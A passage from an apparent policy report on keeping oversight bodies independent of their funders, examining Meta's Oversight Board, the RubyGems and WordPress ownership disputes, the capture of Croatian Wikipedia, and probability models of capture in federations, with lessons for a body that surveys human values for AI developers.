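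The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta, which only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but her summary doesn't give the share it adopted.

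The 75% adoption rate gives every recommendation the same weight. Meta would have the same rate if it accepted 75 recommendations to clarify the wording of rules and rejected 25 that would cost it money or reduce its control. A single topic can also change the rate considerably. The Board made more than 32 recommendations about cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for prominent users, about a tenth of all those Meta had answered. Counting partial adoptions as successes raises the rate further.

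The adoption rate is also a poor measure of independence. It would rise if members learned which requests Meta disliked and stopped making them. Meta might also have made some of the accepted changes anyway.

Specific changes are better evidence. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, credits the Board's recommendations with a crisis protocol for wars and contested elections, and with notices that tell users which rule they broke. In early 2025 Meta also began to let users complete an educational exercise to avoid an account penalty for a first minor violation. Turner reports that, after guidance from the Board, Meta told more users when it had removed their posts because of a government report. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures come from Meta, but they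 measure something users can notice.

Meta has left other requests unmet for years. After Brazil's October 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards work. In an October 2026 statement, the Board complained that Meta still published counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed, and nothing that showed whether the safeguards worked.

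### The end of fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and introduce Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. This was among the largest changes to Meta's moderation since the Board began work. The Board's formal advice on the programme concerned its expansion to other countries. According to Turner, the Board accepted the request for this advice in the second half of 2025. It published its opinion in March 2026, more than a year after the American announcement.

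That sequence was possible because Meta decides when to ask for general policy advice. It can also withdraw a request, as it did in May 2022 after asking for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The Board called the withdrawal "disappointing", Axios reported. The Board can attach policy recommendations to a case about a single post, but it cannot delay a new policy while it deliberates.

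In its March opinion, the Board thought that notes could add information and support free expression, but it warned of harm in repressive states, in countries with large disinformation networks, and during tense elections or armed conflicts. Meta then announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. In September, the Oversight Board (2026) pointed out that some of these countries had the risk factors it had described. It gave Meta credit for testing before a full launch, but Meta had not yet sent the first report the Board had asked for, on how it would decide which countries were suitable. The co-chairs urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

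Platformer's sources also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Carozza wrote in May that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. Outsiders should eventually be able to check this, because the bylaws require the Board's annual report to break down submissions by source.

### Independence or irrelevance

The Board published its warning on Community Notes about a week before Platformer reported the funding talks. It criticized Meta again in September and October, when funding after 2028 was still unsettled. This is reasonable evidence that financial dependence had not silenced it. The evidence would be stronger if the criticism had hurt Meta, because a company can easily tolerate a critic whose advice it does not have to follow, and may even look more accountable for doing so.

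Before joining the Board, Yoshino worried that it might serve as a "heat shield" that protected Meta from regulation. He now says he has seen no evidence of this, and none that the Board slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act. But as a Board member he is hardly neutral, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the Board. Klonick adds that senior people at Meta who once tried to stop the project have come to value it because it does difficult thinking for them. They may have changed their minds because the Board persuaded them, or because it turned out to be less trouble than they had feared.

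Independence depends on what the Board decides and publishes, and relevance on what Meta does afterwards, so each needs its own evidence.

A researcher could test the Board's independence by comparing its work during funding talks with its work at other times. If it overturned Meta less often during talks, or avoided subjects such as elections, that would suggest pressure. The decisions are public, but there are few of them. At around 36 a year, six months of talks would cover about 18 decisions. The margin of error on the share that overturned Meta would be plus or minus 23 percentage points, so only a very large change would stand out. The choice of cases and the wording of recommendations may reveal more than the count of rulings.

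The best evidence of the Board's relevance is a change that went against Meta's interests and that Meta would not otherwise have made. The removal of Hun Sen's video was such a change, but it affected only one post. Advice also has more effect before a company has announced its plan. The Board's formal opinion on fact-checking in the United States came too late to influence Meta's decision.

Meta may also be able to escape scrutiny without influencing any ruling. With half the staff and half the referrals, the Board could remain independent but examine much less of what the company does. Shrinking the Board would not by itself be capture. The lower funding could plausibly be part of a general cut in costs, since Meta has been automating moderation and spending heavily on AI. Even so, users would have less protection if the Board shrank for that reason.

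### Conditions for overseeing AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should set up independent bodies to judge whether particular decisions fit the companies' stated values. They want credible overseers, standards that the company cannot change for convenience, and openness about how the overseers decide and how the company responds. The Oversight Board meets most of their more detailed conditions, with some important exceptions.

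| Condition | The Oversight Board's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | Yes, once Meta has paid; renewal is at its discretion |
| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Yes for members, no for trustees |
| Control over its own membership | Mostly, but trustees chosen by Meta can reject nominees |
| Global representation | Yes, from seven regions |
| External standards | Partly: human rights law, alongside policies that Meta writes |
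| Published, reasoned decisions | Yes |
| A defined and adaptable remit | Yes, but Meta controls much of the scope |
| Public responses to rulings and advice | Yes |

Yoshino and Lemos's condition that funding be irrevocable is too weak. A trust that received $13 million would satisfy it as well as one that received $150 million, and the Board's experience shows that a company can fully comply and still decide how much oversight it gets. Yoshino and Lemos say that a company must not be able to control decisions "by clawing back funding", but a company can renew funding at a lower level without clawing anything back. Their conditions also focus on the people who make decisions. They criticize the one-year terms of the trustees in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust but do not discuss Meta's power to make the Oversight Board's own trustees resign.

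Yoshino values international human rights law as a standard because countries have developed it together over decades and no company can rewrite it. That law has a smaller role under the charter, which requires the Board to decide whether Meta followed its own policies and values, while paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Meta can change those policies, so human rights law affects the Board's decisions mainly because its members choose to rely on it.

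In the *Scaling Laws* interview, Yoshino conceded that if the Board were starting today, it "would not be solely Meta-funded". Several companies would pay, and the Board would cover all their platforms. He had tried to recruit other companies, but one after another refused. They saw the Board as under Meta's control and worried about confidentiality. Some also told him that they loved its opinions and could read them for free. Several platforms told Klonick that their reputations were not bad enough to need a board.

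### A trust for a body that decides no cases

An elicitation body can only publish advice, whereas the Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post. The body's advice also lacks the guarantee of a public reply that the Board's recommendations have. A trust can keep such a body running, but it cannot make a developer use the results. The founder would have to promise a response separately, as Meta did in the Board's bylaws.

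The Board also needs Meta to supply case files, run the appeals system and refer policy questions. A survey group can choose its own questions and recruit its own participants, so a lab cannot stop its work by withholding referrals. But if the group also tests models, it needs access to them, which a trust fund does not secure.

Yoshino and Lemos's condition about external standards needs the most adjustment for an elicitation body. A Board member can compare a ruling with the text of a policy or treaty, but an elicitation body can be held only to its own published method, so the company must not be able to change that method. The people who control the method should be protected from dismissal, and the founder should not be able to replace those who appoint them.

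Surveys are also much cheaper than the Board. The $280 million that Meta had committed by 2022 would have endowed five survey bodies that each spend $2 million a year. A founder unwilling to pay for a full endowment could instead fund the trust five years in advance, with $10 million at the start and another $2 million each January. If the founder stopped paying, the body would still have five years to find other money, assuming costs stayed level. The initial payment would be a fifth of the endowment, but the founder could still end the arrangement with five years' notice, unless a contract obliged it to continue.

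## Foundation ownership in the RubyGems and WordPress disputes

An endowed trust protects an organization's money, but a survey group also needs an owner for assets it cannot quickly replace, such as its list of people who have agreed to answer questions. Open-source software projects, whose code anyone may copy and change, have dealt with this problem for decades. Volunteers in many countries write the code, but someone has to own the web address and pay for the server. If one volunteer does both, everyone else depends on that person's health and goodwill. Many projects therefore ask a nonprofit foundation to hold the shared assets. The foundation can sign contracts, accept donations and outlast its founders, and rival companies can all support it because none of them owns it.

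Five kinds of asset give real control over a software project, and each has a rough counterpart in an elicitation body.

| Asset of a software project | What its holder can do | Counterpart in an elicitation body |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Accept or reject changes to the software | Survey software and the code that combines answers |
| Distribution server | Decide what users receive and who may connect | Publication channel |
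| Domain name | Send visitors to a different server | Web address where people take part and read results |
| Trademark | Stop others from using the name | The body's name |
| Administrator accounts | Let people in or lock them out | Access to the participant panel and raw data |

Administrator accounts matter most from day to day. Whoever holds them can change the code, the server and the list of other administrators, regardless of who legally owns the assets. A departing team can copy open code and published data in minutes, but it would need a new name and web address. A copied list of participants is of little use if those people agreed to hear only from the original organization.

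### RubyGems before the dispute

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. A tool called RubyGems installs them, another, Bundler, works out which versions are compatible, and almost every Ruby application downloads its gems from one server, RubyGems.org.

*The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) recounts that the nonprofit Ruby Central started in 2001 as a conference organizer and helped pay for the server from the beginning. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a group that paid some of the maintainers, the programmers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. The merger agreement let Ruby Central continue that group's fundraising and programmes, but Brockmeier found nothing in it that transferred control of the two tools. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025), however, points out that the projects' own description files had named Ruby Central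 as their manager since the merger, and claims authority over the code "commensurate with this management responsibility".

Nobody had to settle the question while money was plentiful. In June 2025 Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, told a conference that Ruby Central had not raised enough to cover the year's $1.4 million budget. About 62% of the funding had come from grants, which were running out, and about 23% from members and corporate sponsors. The software company Sidekiq also withdrew its sponsorship of $250,000 a year, 18% of the budget, because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson to speak at its last RailsConf. Hansson created the web framework Ruby on Rails, and his political writing has divided Ruby programmers. He also sits on the board of Shopify, an e-commerce company that was Ruby Central's other big sponsor and runs one of the world's largest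 Ruby applications.

heise online's *Ruby Central* describes the nonprofit as almost financially dependent on Shopify after Sidekiq left. The published figures support a weaker claim. Shopify had promised $1 million over four years, which averages $250,000 a year, the same as Sidekiq's contribution. If the percentages from June apply to the 2025 budget, members and sponsors together provided about $320,000. Shopify could then have supplied most of the sponsorship but less than a fifth of the whole budget, unless it was also paying for other things. It did lend engineers as well. With the grants ending, though, even a fifth would have been hard to replace.

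### The removals of September 2025

Two of the people with the most access were leaving. André Arko had led the Bundler team for many years and founded Ruby Together. In June he gave up an advisory role at Ruby Central over Hansson's invitation, but kept a paid on-call shift. Samuel Giddins, the staff security engineer, gave notice in August. A week later Arko announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler, with Giddins on the team.

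The fullest record of what followed is *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (Schneeman, 2026), which Ruby Central published in March 2026. Schneeman worked from access logs, internal messages and interviews. He was an insider but had no part in the decisions, having joined Ruby Central's open-source committee in October 2025, after the events.

The code was hosted on GitHub, in an account with several levels. An administrator at the top level could remove anyone below. Five people had administrative power, and Haught was not one of them. Evan Phoenix had held it on Ruby Central's behalf until Arko removed him in February 2025. The same account contained some of the private code that ran the server, and membership of certain GitHub teams determined who could install new code on the server. Ruby Central therefore needed control of the account, which it did not have, to shut a departing contractor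 out of its own server.

On 10 September, at Haught's request, a maintainer named Hiroshi Shibata made Haught a top-level administrator and took that status away from Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde. The logs show that the three could still edit the main repositories and run the server, although early accounts reported that everybody else had lost their rights. Six days later, Shibata made the three top-level administrators again and let Haught remain one. Emde, meanwhile, drafted rules under which the maintainers would vote on removals.

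On 17 September Haught met several maintainers by video. The four who spoke opposed giving a Ruby Central employee any access to the GitHub account. They argued that administrators should earn their place by contributing code, and that Ruby Central could make its own copy of whatever it needed. The next day Ruby Central's board voted to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the server and suspend their right to change the code. Haught carried out the decision and removed four people from the top-level account, not knowing that this would end all their access. One of them was David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor, whom nobody had meant to push out. He declined an invitation to return. By the end of the month six long-standing contributors had gone.

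Copying the code, as the maintainers suggested, would have avoided the whole dispute. Ruby Central responded in its October update that a copy would have been easy to make, but users would not have received it as long as individuals could still publish the official gems from any source they liked. This is a fair point about the two tools, but it is less persuasive about the server, where Ruby Central could choose which code to run.

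Ruby Central's control of the accounts was also incomplete. On 30 September Arko emailed Haught that he could still get into the server's production systems. Screenshots published within minutes showed access to the root account, which has full control of the servers, according to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025). Ruby Central had dismissed Arko, but he kept this access to its servers for almost two weeks, while it controlled repositories that it may not have owned.

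On 17 October Yukihiro Matsumoto, the creator of Ruby, announced that the language's core team would take over the repositories. LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership* quotes his aim of giving the community "long-term stability and continuity". The two tools had never belonged to the core team. Emde and Rodríguez told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. In a statement that day, Ruby Central said it would share management of the tools and continue to own and operate RubyGems.org.

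### Shopify's disputed role

Drapper makes the most serious accusation in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*. A Ruby programmer who worked at Shopify until 2022, he spoke to about a dozen people involved and watched a recording of the video meeting. He reports that Shopify demanded that Ruby Central take full control of the repositories and the two official gems by a set deadline, and that Shopify threatened to stop funding Ruby Central and insisted on excluding Arko. Shopify also supplied engineers to take over the on-call shifts. His sources for the demand are anonymous. He lists what he could not find out, including how each director voted, and he later withdrew one piece of evidence after a former Shopify engineer explained it.

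Ruby Central denies nearly all of this. Its October update describes an internal timetable for closing the accounts of people who had left, with "no sponsor-imposed funding deadline". It says sponsors received briefings but took no part in the decision. Jean Boussier, who left Shopify in August 2025 after friction with its chief executive, wrote that two former colleagues had assured him Shopify never threatened to withdraw or withhold money.

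The denial is hard to reconcile with what the board's treasurer, Dumlao, had written a month earlier. *A board member's perspective of the RubyGems controversy* described a deadline by which Ruby Central had to put controls in place "or lose the funding that we use to keep those things online". Dumlao thought that voting the other way would have begun the process of closing Ruby Central. He named no sponsor, but he described the deadline as one "we agreed to", which suggests that Ruby Central did not set it alone. Rodríguez and Arko also say that people told them the removals were a condition of sponsorship, and Rodríguez named Shopify.

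Schneeman's report contains the best evidence for the other side. On 26 August, Haught wrote to the committee that he had already been planning on "accelerating removing André" and that Arko's new tool made this more urgent. He sent the message before the early-September conference where, according to one of Drapper's sources, companies offered long-term money in return for removals. Schneeman interviewed five people who attended a meeting there and concluded that the outcome would have been the same without it.

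That conclusion concerns only one meeting, whereas Drapper's sources describe pressure that began earlier. It also explains why Haught wanted Arko off the server better than it explains why the board took control of the code. Schneeman does not name Shopify or discuss the treasurer's deadline, a strange omission from a report meant to explain the vote.

Ufuk Kayserilioglu, a Shopify employee, also sat on both Ruby Central's board and its open-source committee. When he joined the board, Shopify (2024) called it "an important step in our ongoing collaboration with Ruby Central". In a later update from Ruby Central (2025), he described the role as a personal commitment that Shopify neither directed nor guided. On the evening of 18 September he received administrator rights and removed fifteen developers from GitHub teams, nearly all of them inactive for years. None of this shows that he acted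 for Shopify. Ruby Central's assurance that sponsors had no governing role was true of Shopify as a company, but one of its employees did have such a role.

Wintermeyer, in *Who owns an open source project?*, calls the reports of an ultimatum unsubstantiated, and Shopify's part in it remains so. The documents show that the board believed it would lose funding if it did not act, and that a director had his own reasons for wanting one maintainer removed. They do not show who set the funding condition or exactly what it required. Capture requires an identifiable act by the outside party, so the charge against Shopify is unproved on this evidence.

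### A foundation short of money

The dispute did not solve Ruby Central's financial problems. In late March 2026 its board admitted that it had not engaged the maintainers as it should have. It also reported that an independent security audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed. Arko (2026) gave a more favourable account in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central*, writing that three reviews had found no evidence of compromised data, accounts or gems. Both statements can be true, because reviewers could not have found evidence of an intrusion in logs that no longer existed.

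In April two new directors of Ruby Central announced in a letter that the organization was in "real financial jeopardy". It had parted with its executive director and its chief financial officer, and the directors were taking on staff work. They blamed budgets that relied on optimistic guesses about when money would arrive.

Their remedy was the Ruby Alliance, a group of companies that would give money and engineering time. In return, the companies' developers would "help shape priorities", according to the letter. Six months earlier, Ruby Central had stressed that sponsorship carried no authority over its work. The new arrangement gives sponsors a formal voice they did not have before, though an open arrangement is better than a hidden one.

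Shopify's four-year programme ended in June 2026. Ruby Central's *Ruby Shield*, a review of the programme, credits it with round-the-clock coverage of the server and stronger login security, and argues that such work should not "rest on the generosity of a single company". Shopify then joined the Alliance, as Ruby Central announced in *Shopify Joins the Ruby Alliance*. Arko describes this as a return after nine months away, which does not fit with a programme that ran until June, and payment dates would resolve the discrepancy.

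Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, makes a stronger criticism of the Alliance. Two of its first three members, Gusto and Thoughtbot, employ two of Ruby Central's five directors, so some of the people who decide how to spend the money work for the companies that give it. The directors choose their own successors, and programmers who depend on the server have no vote. Arko is not a neutral witness, since Ruby Central has threatened to sue him and he claims to own the name Bundler, but outsiders can check who employs the directors.

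### WordPress and its privately owned server

WordPress is open-source software for running websites. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded it, runs Automattic, which owns the hosting service WordPress.com and is the project's largest funder. The WordPress Foundation, a nonprofit with a small board, holds the WordPress trademark, but Mullenweg personally owns WordPress.org, the site from which WordPress installations fetch updates and plugins (add-ons that give a website extra features).

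*WP23*, Mullenweg's post for the software's 23rd birthday in May 2026, reported that 46% of all WordPress installations had moved to a new version within a week of its release, most of them automatically. Quick updates are good for security, but they also mean that the owner of one website can change the software on tens of millions of others.

In September 2024 Mullenweg gave a talk about private equity hollowing out open-source communities, aimed at WP Engine, a hosting company backed by the investment firm Silver Lake. He then blocked WP Engine from WordPress.org, which cut its customers off from their usual source of updates. In October WordPress.org took over the listing of WP Engine's popular plugin Advanced Custom Fields. The code was open, so anybody could have published a rival version under another name. Taking over the listing had a greater effect because websites already using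 the plugin would receive the replacement as an ordinary update.

Hansson was among those appalled. Drapper recalls that Hansson compared it to the operators of RubyGems.org seizing the official Rails gems and locking out the team behind them. A year later, Hansson praised Ruby Central for making "the right moves".

The foundation could not stop either step because it did not own the site. WP Engine had to go to court, and in December 2024 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that restored the company's access and its plugin listing while the case continued. The lawsuit was still under way in May 2026, when Mullenweg complained that WP Engine was trying to dissolve the foundation. This is one party's account, from a post that pleads with readers to make WP Engine stop. If it is accurate, the foundation could be dissolved in a dispute over a site it never controlled.

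Events at Automattic then showed how little power the company's board had over WordPress.org. Cole (2026), in *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'*, reported that Mullenweg told staff on 9 September 2026 that the directors had voted, against his objection, to put him on paid leave. The chief financial officer became interim chief executive. By 12 September the company was confirming Mullenweg as chairman and chief executive again, with the board's "full support". It explained neither decision, according to Dina (2026) in *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*. Mullenweg kept control of WordPress.org throughout because he owns the site personally, and the directors' power to dismiss him as chief executive does not extend to it. Had he stayed on leave, Automattic would have depended on a server controlled by its suspended chief executive.

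### How a foundation passes on pressure

Without a foundation behind RubyGems, a company that wanted a maintainer removed would have had to persuade the other administrators, and on 9 September 2025 the two whom Haught consulted refused to push Arko out of the code projects without his consent. With a foundation, a majority of a small board only had to fear losing money, and the board could then act against the people doing the work. This holds whether or not Shopify made the threat, because Dumlao's account shows that believing it was enough.

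Maintainers, however, have interests of their own. In August 2025 Ruby Central wanted to save the $48,000 a year it spent on backup on-call shifts. Arko offered to cover the shifts for free in exchange for the server's access logs, which record who downloads which gems and include IP addresses. A third party would pay for data drawn from the logs. Arko says he wanted only company-level information, with nothing about individuals. Haught advised the committee against the deal, citing the privacy policy and the risk to Ruby Central's reputation, and it never went ahead.

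In this case, foundation ownership worked as people hope it will. Nobody disputed that Ruby Central owned the server and its logs, so its refusal was enough to end the matter, even though it was desperate for cash. A written policy, then five months old, gave the committee an impersonal reason to refuse. Ruby Central published the exchange in October to justify its treatment of Arko, so it is a selective record of their dealings, but Arko does not deny making the offer.

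An organization that collects human values faces the same temptation with its raw data. A lab might offer to pay for a year of surveys in exchange for every participant's full answers, which would be worth far more to it than published averages. If a foundation clearly owns the data and has promised participants not to sell it, the research director cannot accept the offer alone. But if the foundation depends on the lab to pay its own salaries, it may accept the offer itself.

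An organization that holds the assets and also has to raise money is vulnerable to its funders. Ruby Central had a payroll, so it had a great deal to lose when a sponsor left. The WordPress Foundation has no employees, so a threat to cut its budget would achieve little. An elicitation body could split the two jobs between separate organizations. One would run the surveys, hire staff and raise money. The other would only own the name, the web address, the panel agreements and a backup of the data, and license them to the first. If the second organization cost $50,000 a year, a $1.25 million endowment would cover it with annual withdrawals of 4%.

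The directors of such a holder would still have to be willing to use its power. If a funder captured the survey organization, they would have to notice and then take the name away from people they probably knew well. A small, unpaid board that meets twice a year could easily miss a change in the questions' wording. The licence could help by requiring the directors to respond to listed events that outsiders can verify, such as an unexplained departure from the published method.

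### What a foundation has to own

In both disputes the outcome depended on details that people had neglected for years. The WordPress Foundation had the name but not the server. Ruby Central had the server without a clear title to the code, and Haught seems to have known it. *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* (Arko, 2026) quotes a message from 18 September, the day of the removals, in which Haught warned against a legal bind that would make Ruby Central take control of the entire codebase, which "we all agree, that is not proper or correct". The board went ahead despite lacking clear title. This is worrying for anyone relying on ownership as a safeguard, because the maintainers' rights had no practical effect once Haught had an administrator account.

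The transfer put the code with Matsumoto's team, which has more standing among Ruby programmers than Ruby Central's board, but it did not establish who had owned the code before. Arko's claim to the Bundler name was still unresolved in July 2026. A foundation can avoid such uncertainty only by getting written transfers early, while everyone is on good terms. In its first public defence, *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025), Ruby Central appealed instead to a "fiduciary duty to safeguard the supply chain". Directors have a duty to look after their organization's property, but that duty does not give the organization ownership of somebody else's project.

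Of an elicitation body's assets, the participant panel is the most likely to be controlled by someone else. If a commercial panel company recruits the participants, it usually keeps their contact details. The foundation may then own the name, the software and every published dataset but be unable to question the same people again if the company refuses to cooperate. The company might refuse because an AI lab is a much bigger customer. A foundation can reduce this risk by asking participants, when they sign up, whether it may contact them directly or through another firm.

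Administrator accounts also need safeguards. After the dispute, Ruby Central wrote a checklist of every access point to revoke when someone leaves. It had no such checklist in September. An organization that collects human values could go further and require two people from different organizations to approve the removal of an administrator or the export of raw data. On GitHub, one person removed four people with a single action, without any warning of how much access they would lose. A second approver might have checked what the action would do before approving it.

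## Federation and the ability to leave

Requiring two organizations to approve a sensitive step is no protection if the same funder controls both. Federations have the same problem on a larger scale. A *federation* is a group of self-governing bodies that share standards, with none controlling the rest. Nine national institutes that agree on common questions form a federation if each has its own director, income and participants. A survey company with offices in nine countries is not a federation, because head office can dismiss the manager in Brazil or rewrite the Brazilian questionnaire. The test is whether a member could refuse an instruction from the centre and still carry out its next survey.

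Federation protects against capture because a captor has to win over several bodies to change the combined result, and because members can leave if the federation goes wrong. The possibility of leaving also gives the centre a reason to listen to complaints from inside, since it might otherwise lose, say, four of its nine countries. But leaving can also help a captor. If a captor controls three of nine members and four of the other six leave in protest, the captor has a majority of the five that remain and probably keeps the federation's name.

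### Nine bodies with one funder

Suppose nine bodies survey the public on the same subject, and each has a 20% chance of capture over some period. If the risks are independent, so that the capture of one body makes no other capture more likely, the chance that at least five of the nine are captured is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{9-k} \approx 0.02$$

If nine federated bodies each have an independent 20% risk of capture, the chance that a majority are captured is about 2%, a tenth of the risk for a single body. However, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, so the federation should expect to have a captured member.

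The harm a captured member can do depends on how the federation combines results. If a federation of nine members publishes a simple average, shifting the captured member's figure by 18 points moves the average by 2. If it publishes only statements that all nine support, one captured member can block any statement.

If all nine bodies rely on one funder, and that funder has a 20% chance of capturing them all at once, the risk of a captured majority is 20%, the same as for one body. Most real federations would fall between this case and full independence, with separate local risks and a smaller shared one.

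| Arrangement | Majority captured | At least one captured |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 20% |
| Nine bodies, independent 20% risks | 2% | 87% |
| Nine bodies, one shared 20% risk | 20% | 20% |
| Nine bodies, independent 20% risks and a shared 5% risk | 7% | 87% |
| 21 bodies, independent 20% risks and a shared 5% risk | 5% | 99% |

Adding twelve bodies in the last row helps only a little, because the risk of a captured majority cannot fall below the 5% risk that all members share. Halving that shared risk would help slightly more, lowering the figure for nine bodies to 4.4%. Independence between members therefore matters more than their number. Members also need to be reasonably hard to capture individually. If each of the nine had a 60% chance of capture, the chance of a captured majority would be 73%, and a single body would be safer.

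### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

One objection to federation is that local autonomy protects whoever captures a member group, because outsiders have no right to interfere. Wikipedia has had this problem. Its more than 300 language editions share a few founding principles, but each edition writes and enforces its own rules and chooses its own administrators, who can block other editors. Central oversight is limited and comes mainly from the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation, whose staff rarely intervene in local matters, and from elected volunteers called stewards.

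From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac described the concentration camp, which Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". The administrators were insiders, and no state, funder or platform is known to have directed them, but one could exploit the same weaknesses.

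In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) tried to explain why the Croatian Wikipedia's neighbouring editions escaped capture. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are mutually intelligible, but each has its own edition, and there is also an older one in "Serbo-Croatian". The researchers interviewed 15 people in 2022: five with roles across Wikipedia, five editors of the Croatian edition, four of the Serbian and one of the English. They concluded that three features together had made the Croatian edition vulnerable.

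One possible reason Croatian Wikipedia was captured is its value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about 4 million devices a month, and nationalist stories appealed to readers of both. The Bosnian edition had about a quarter as many readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had half as many and no national identity to exploit. This may explain why nobody took over those two, but it doesn't explain why the Croatian and Serbian editions fared differently, since they were equally attractive targets.

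The Serbian and Croatian editions distributed power differently. One of the Serbian edition's founders recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and giving anyone who stayed for two the right to appoint others. On the Croatian edition, one person was for a time practically the only active editor with that right. According to a steward, the ruling group there gave friends the job of policing fake accounts, and one of these friends later fabricated evidence.

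The third feature was a lack of formal rules. The Croatian edition had no written procedure for removing administrators and no policy on when they could block somebody. The Serbian edition had a written removal procedure, and only accounts at least three months old could vote in it, which made it harder to stuff the ballot with fake users. Serbia also had a well-organized local Wikimedia association, a nonprofit whose existence drew outside attention to the project.

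This account is plausible but rests mainly on two cases. Serbian Wikipedia was both more open and more rule-bound, so the comparison cannot show which of these protected it. It also had far more active editors (318 a month against 181). None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, so they interviewed people in English, and two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the takeover did not reply.

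The case also shows the limits of leaving. Many editors gave up on the Croatian edition, which left fewer people to resist the group in charge. Others moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one editor called a project for "refugees". But search engines favoured the national editions, and the same editor thought most Croatian internet users did not know the Serbo-Croatian one existed. The editors who moved could write accurate articles there, but they could not reach their former readers.

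### A centre strong enough to intervene

The wider community eventually stepped in. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, editors had complained since about 2007 and newspapers had covered the problem since 2010. In November 2020, after a public discussion among editors from many editions, the group's leader was banned from every Wikimedia project. Other administrators lost their posts around the same time. The Wikimedia Foundation commissioned an outside expert to investigate only after that discussion had begun, and published the results in June 2021.

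The expert recommended rebuilding local rules, choosing administrators jointly with the related editions, and exploring a full merger with the Serbo-Croatian edition. The case for merging was that separate national editions had let editors sort themselves by political viewpoint, so each edition lost the disagreement that usually limits bias in articles. A federation of elicitation bodies could have the same problem if its members grouped along ideological lines. The expert also criticized the use of public discussions to resolve such cases and saw a "significant weakness" in Wikipedia's global governance. A Foundation official conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

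The remedy for local capture is therefore a central body that can act against a member, and it should not take 13 years to do so. The Foundation has sometimes acted more directly, as in 2021, when it banned several administrators of the Chinese-language edition after an internal investigation into what it called "infiltration concerns". Kharazian and colleagues cite press reports that these administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint and meddled in elections.

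A centre with such powers becomes worth capturing. If it can replace any member's leadership, and has the same 20% risk of capture as each member, the federation is no safer than a single organization. It would be better if the centre could only suspend a member from the combined results, with the other members making that decision. A suspended member could still run surveys and publish under its own name.

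Setting the number of votes needed to suspend a member involves a trade-off. Suppose one of the nine members is accused and the other eight vote. Each voter has an independent 20% chance of being captured, and all captured voters vote as a single captor wishes.

| Votes needed out of eight | Captor can suspend an honest member | Captor can protect a captured member |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1% | 6% |
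| Six | 0.1% | 20% |

Five votes looks better on these figures, because a suspended member can appeal to the public, whereas a protected one keeps distorting the results. But the figures in the table depend on honest members being able to recognize capture. To do that, they would need each other's raw data and a record of every change in method. Croatian Wikipedia's history was largely public, yet outsiders took years to act on it, partly because few of them could read the articles.

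### Two exits from open-source disputes

The WordPress and RubyGems disputes each led people to build an alternative to a server they no longer trusted. Both alternatives worked technically and were still active in late 2026, but neither has replaced the original.

After Matt Mullenweg used WordPress.org against WP Engine, volunteers created FAIR (Federated and Independent Repositories), a system for distributing WordPress plugins from many servers. WordPress normally identifies a plugin by a short name that it looks up on WordPress.org. FAIR gives each plugin a cryptographic identity that stays the same wherever the code is hosted, so a developer removed from one server can move to another without losing users. Website owners can also choose who screens plugins for them, or turn the built-in screening off.

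The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that houses many open-source projects, launched FAIR in June 2025. The announcement named no sponsors, which Brockmeier (2025), in *FAIR package management for WordPress*, found somewhat unusual. Funding never came, and in early 2026 two of the founders, Joost de Valk and Karim Marucchi, stopped working on FAIR. They explained in *FAIR, WordPress, and Knowing When to Stop* that hosting companies did not want to pay for the system or build it into their services, and concluded that "if the ecosystem won't fund neutrality, neutrality won't materialize".

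In a post titled *FAIR*, a co-chair of the project's technical committee wrote that some big company had to go first, but none would take the risk because they feared retaliation. The urgency had also faded. *What's going on with FAIR package manager* (2026) observes that the WordPress conflict cooled faster than anyone expected, and that adopting FAIR by then still meant taking sides in it.

The remaining volunteers carried on without a formal board. In *Second star to the right and straight on till morning…*, FAIR announced a turn towards TYPO3, a website system popular in German-speaking Europe. TYPO3 has about 2,400 extensions in its main modern repository, compared with more than 60,000 plugins for WordPress. FAIR (2026) released version 1.4.1 of its WordPress plugin in August and has since released 1.5.0. There appears to be no public figure for how many websites use the plugin.

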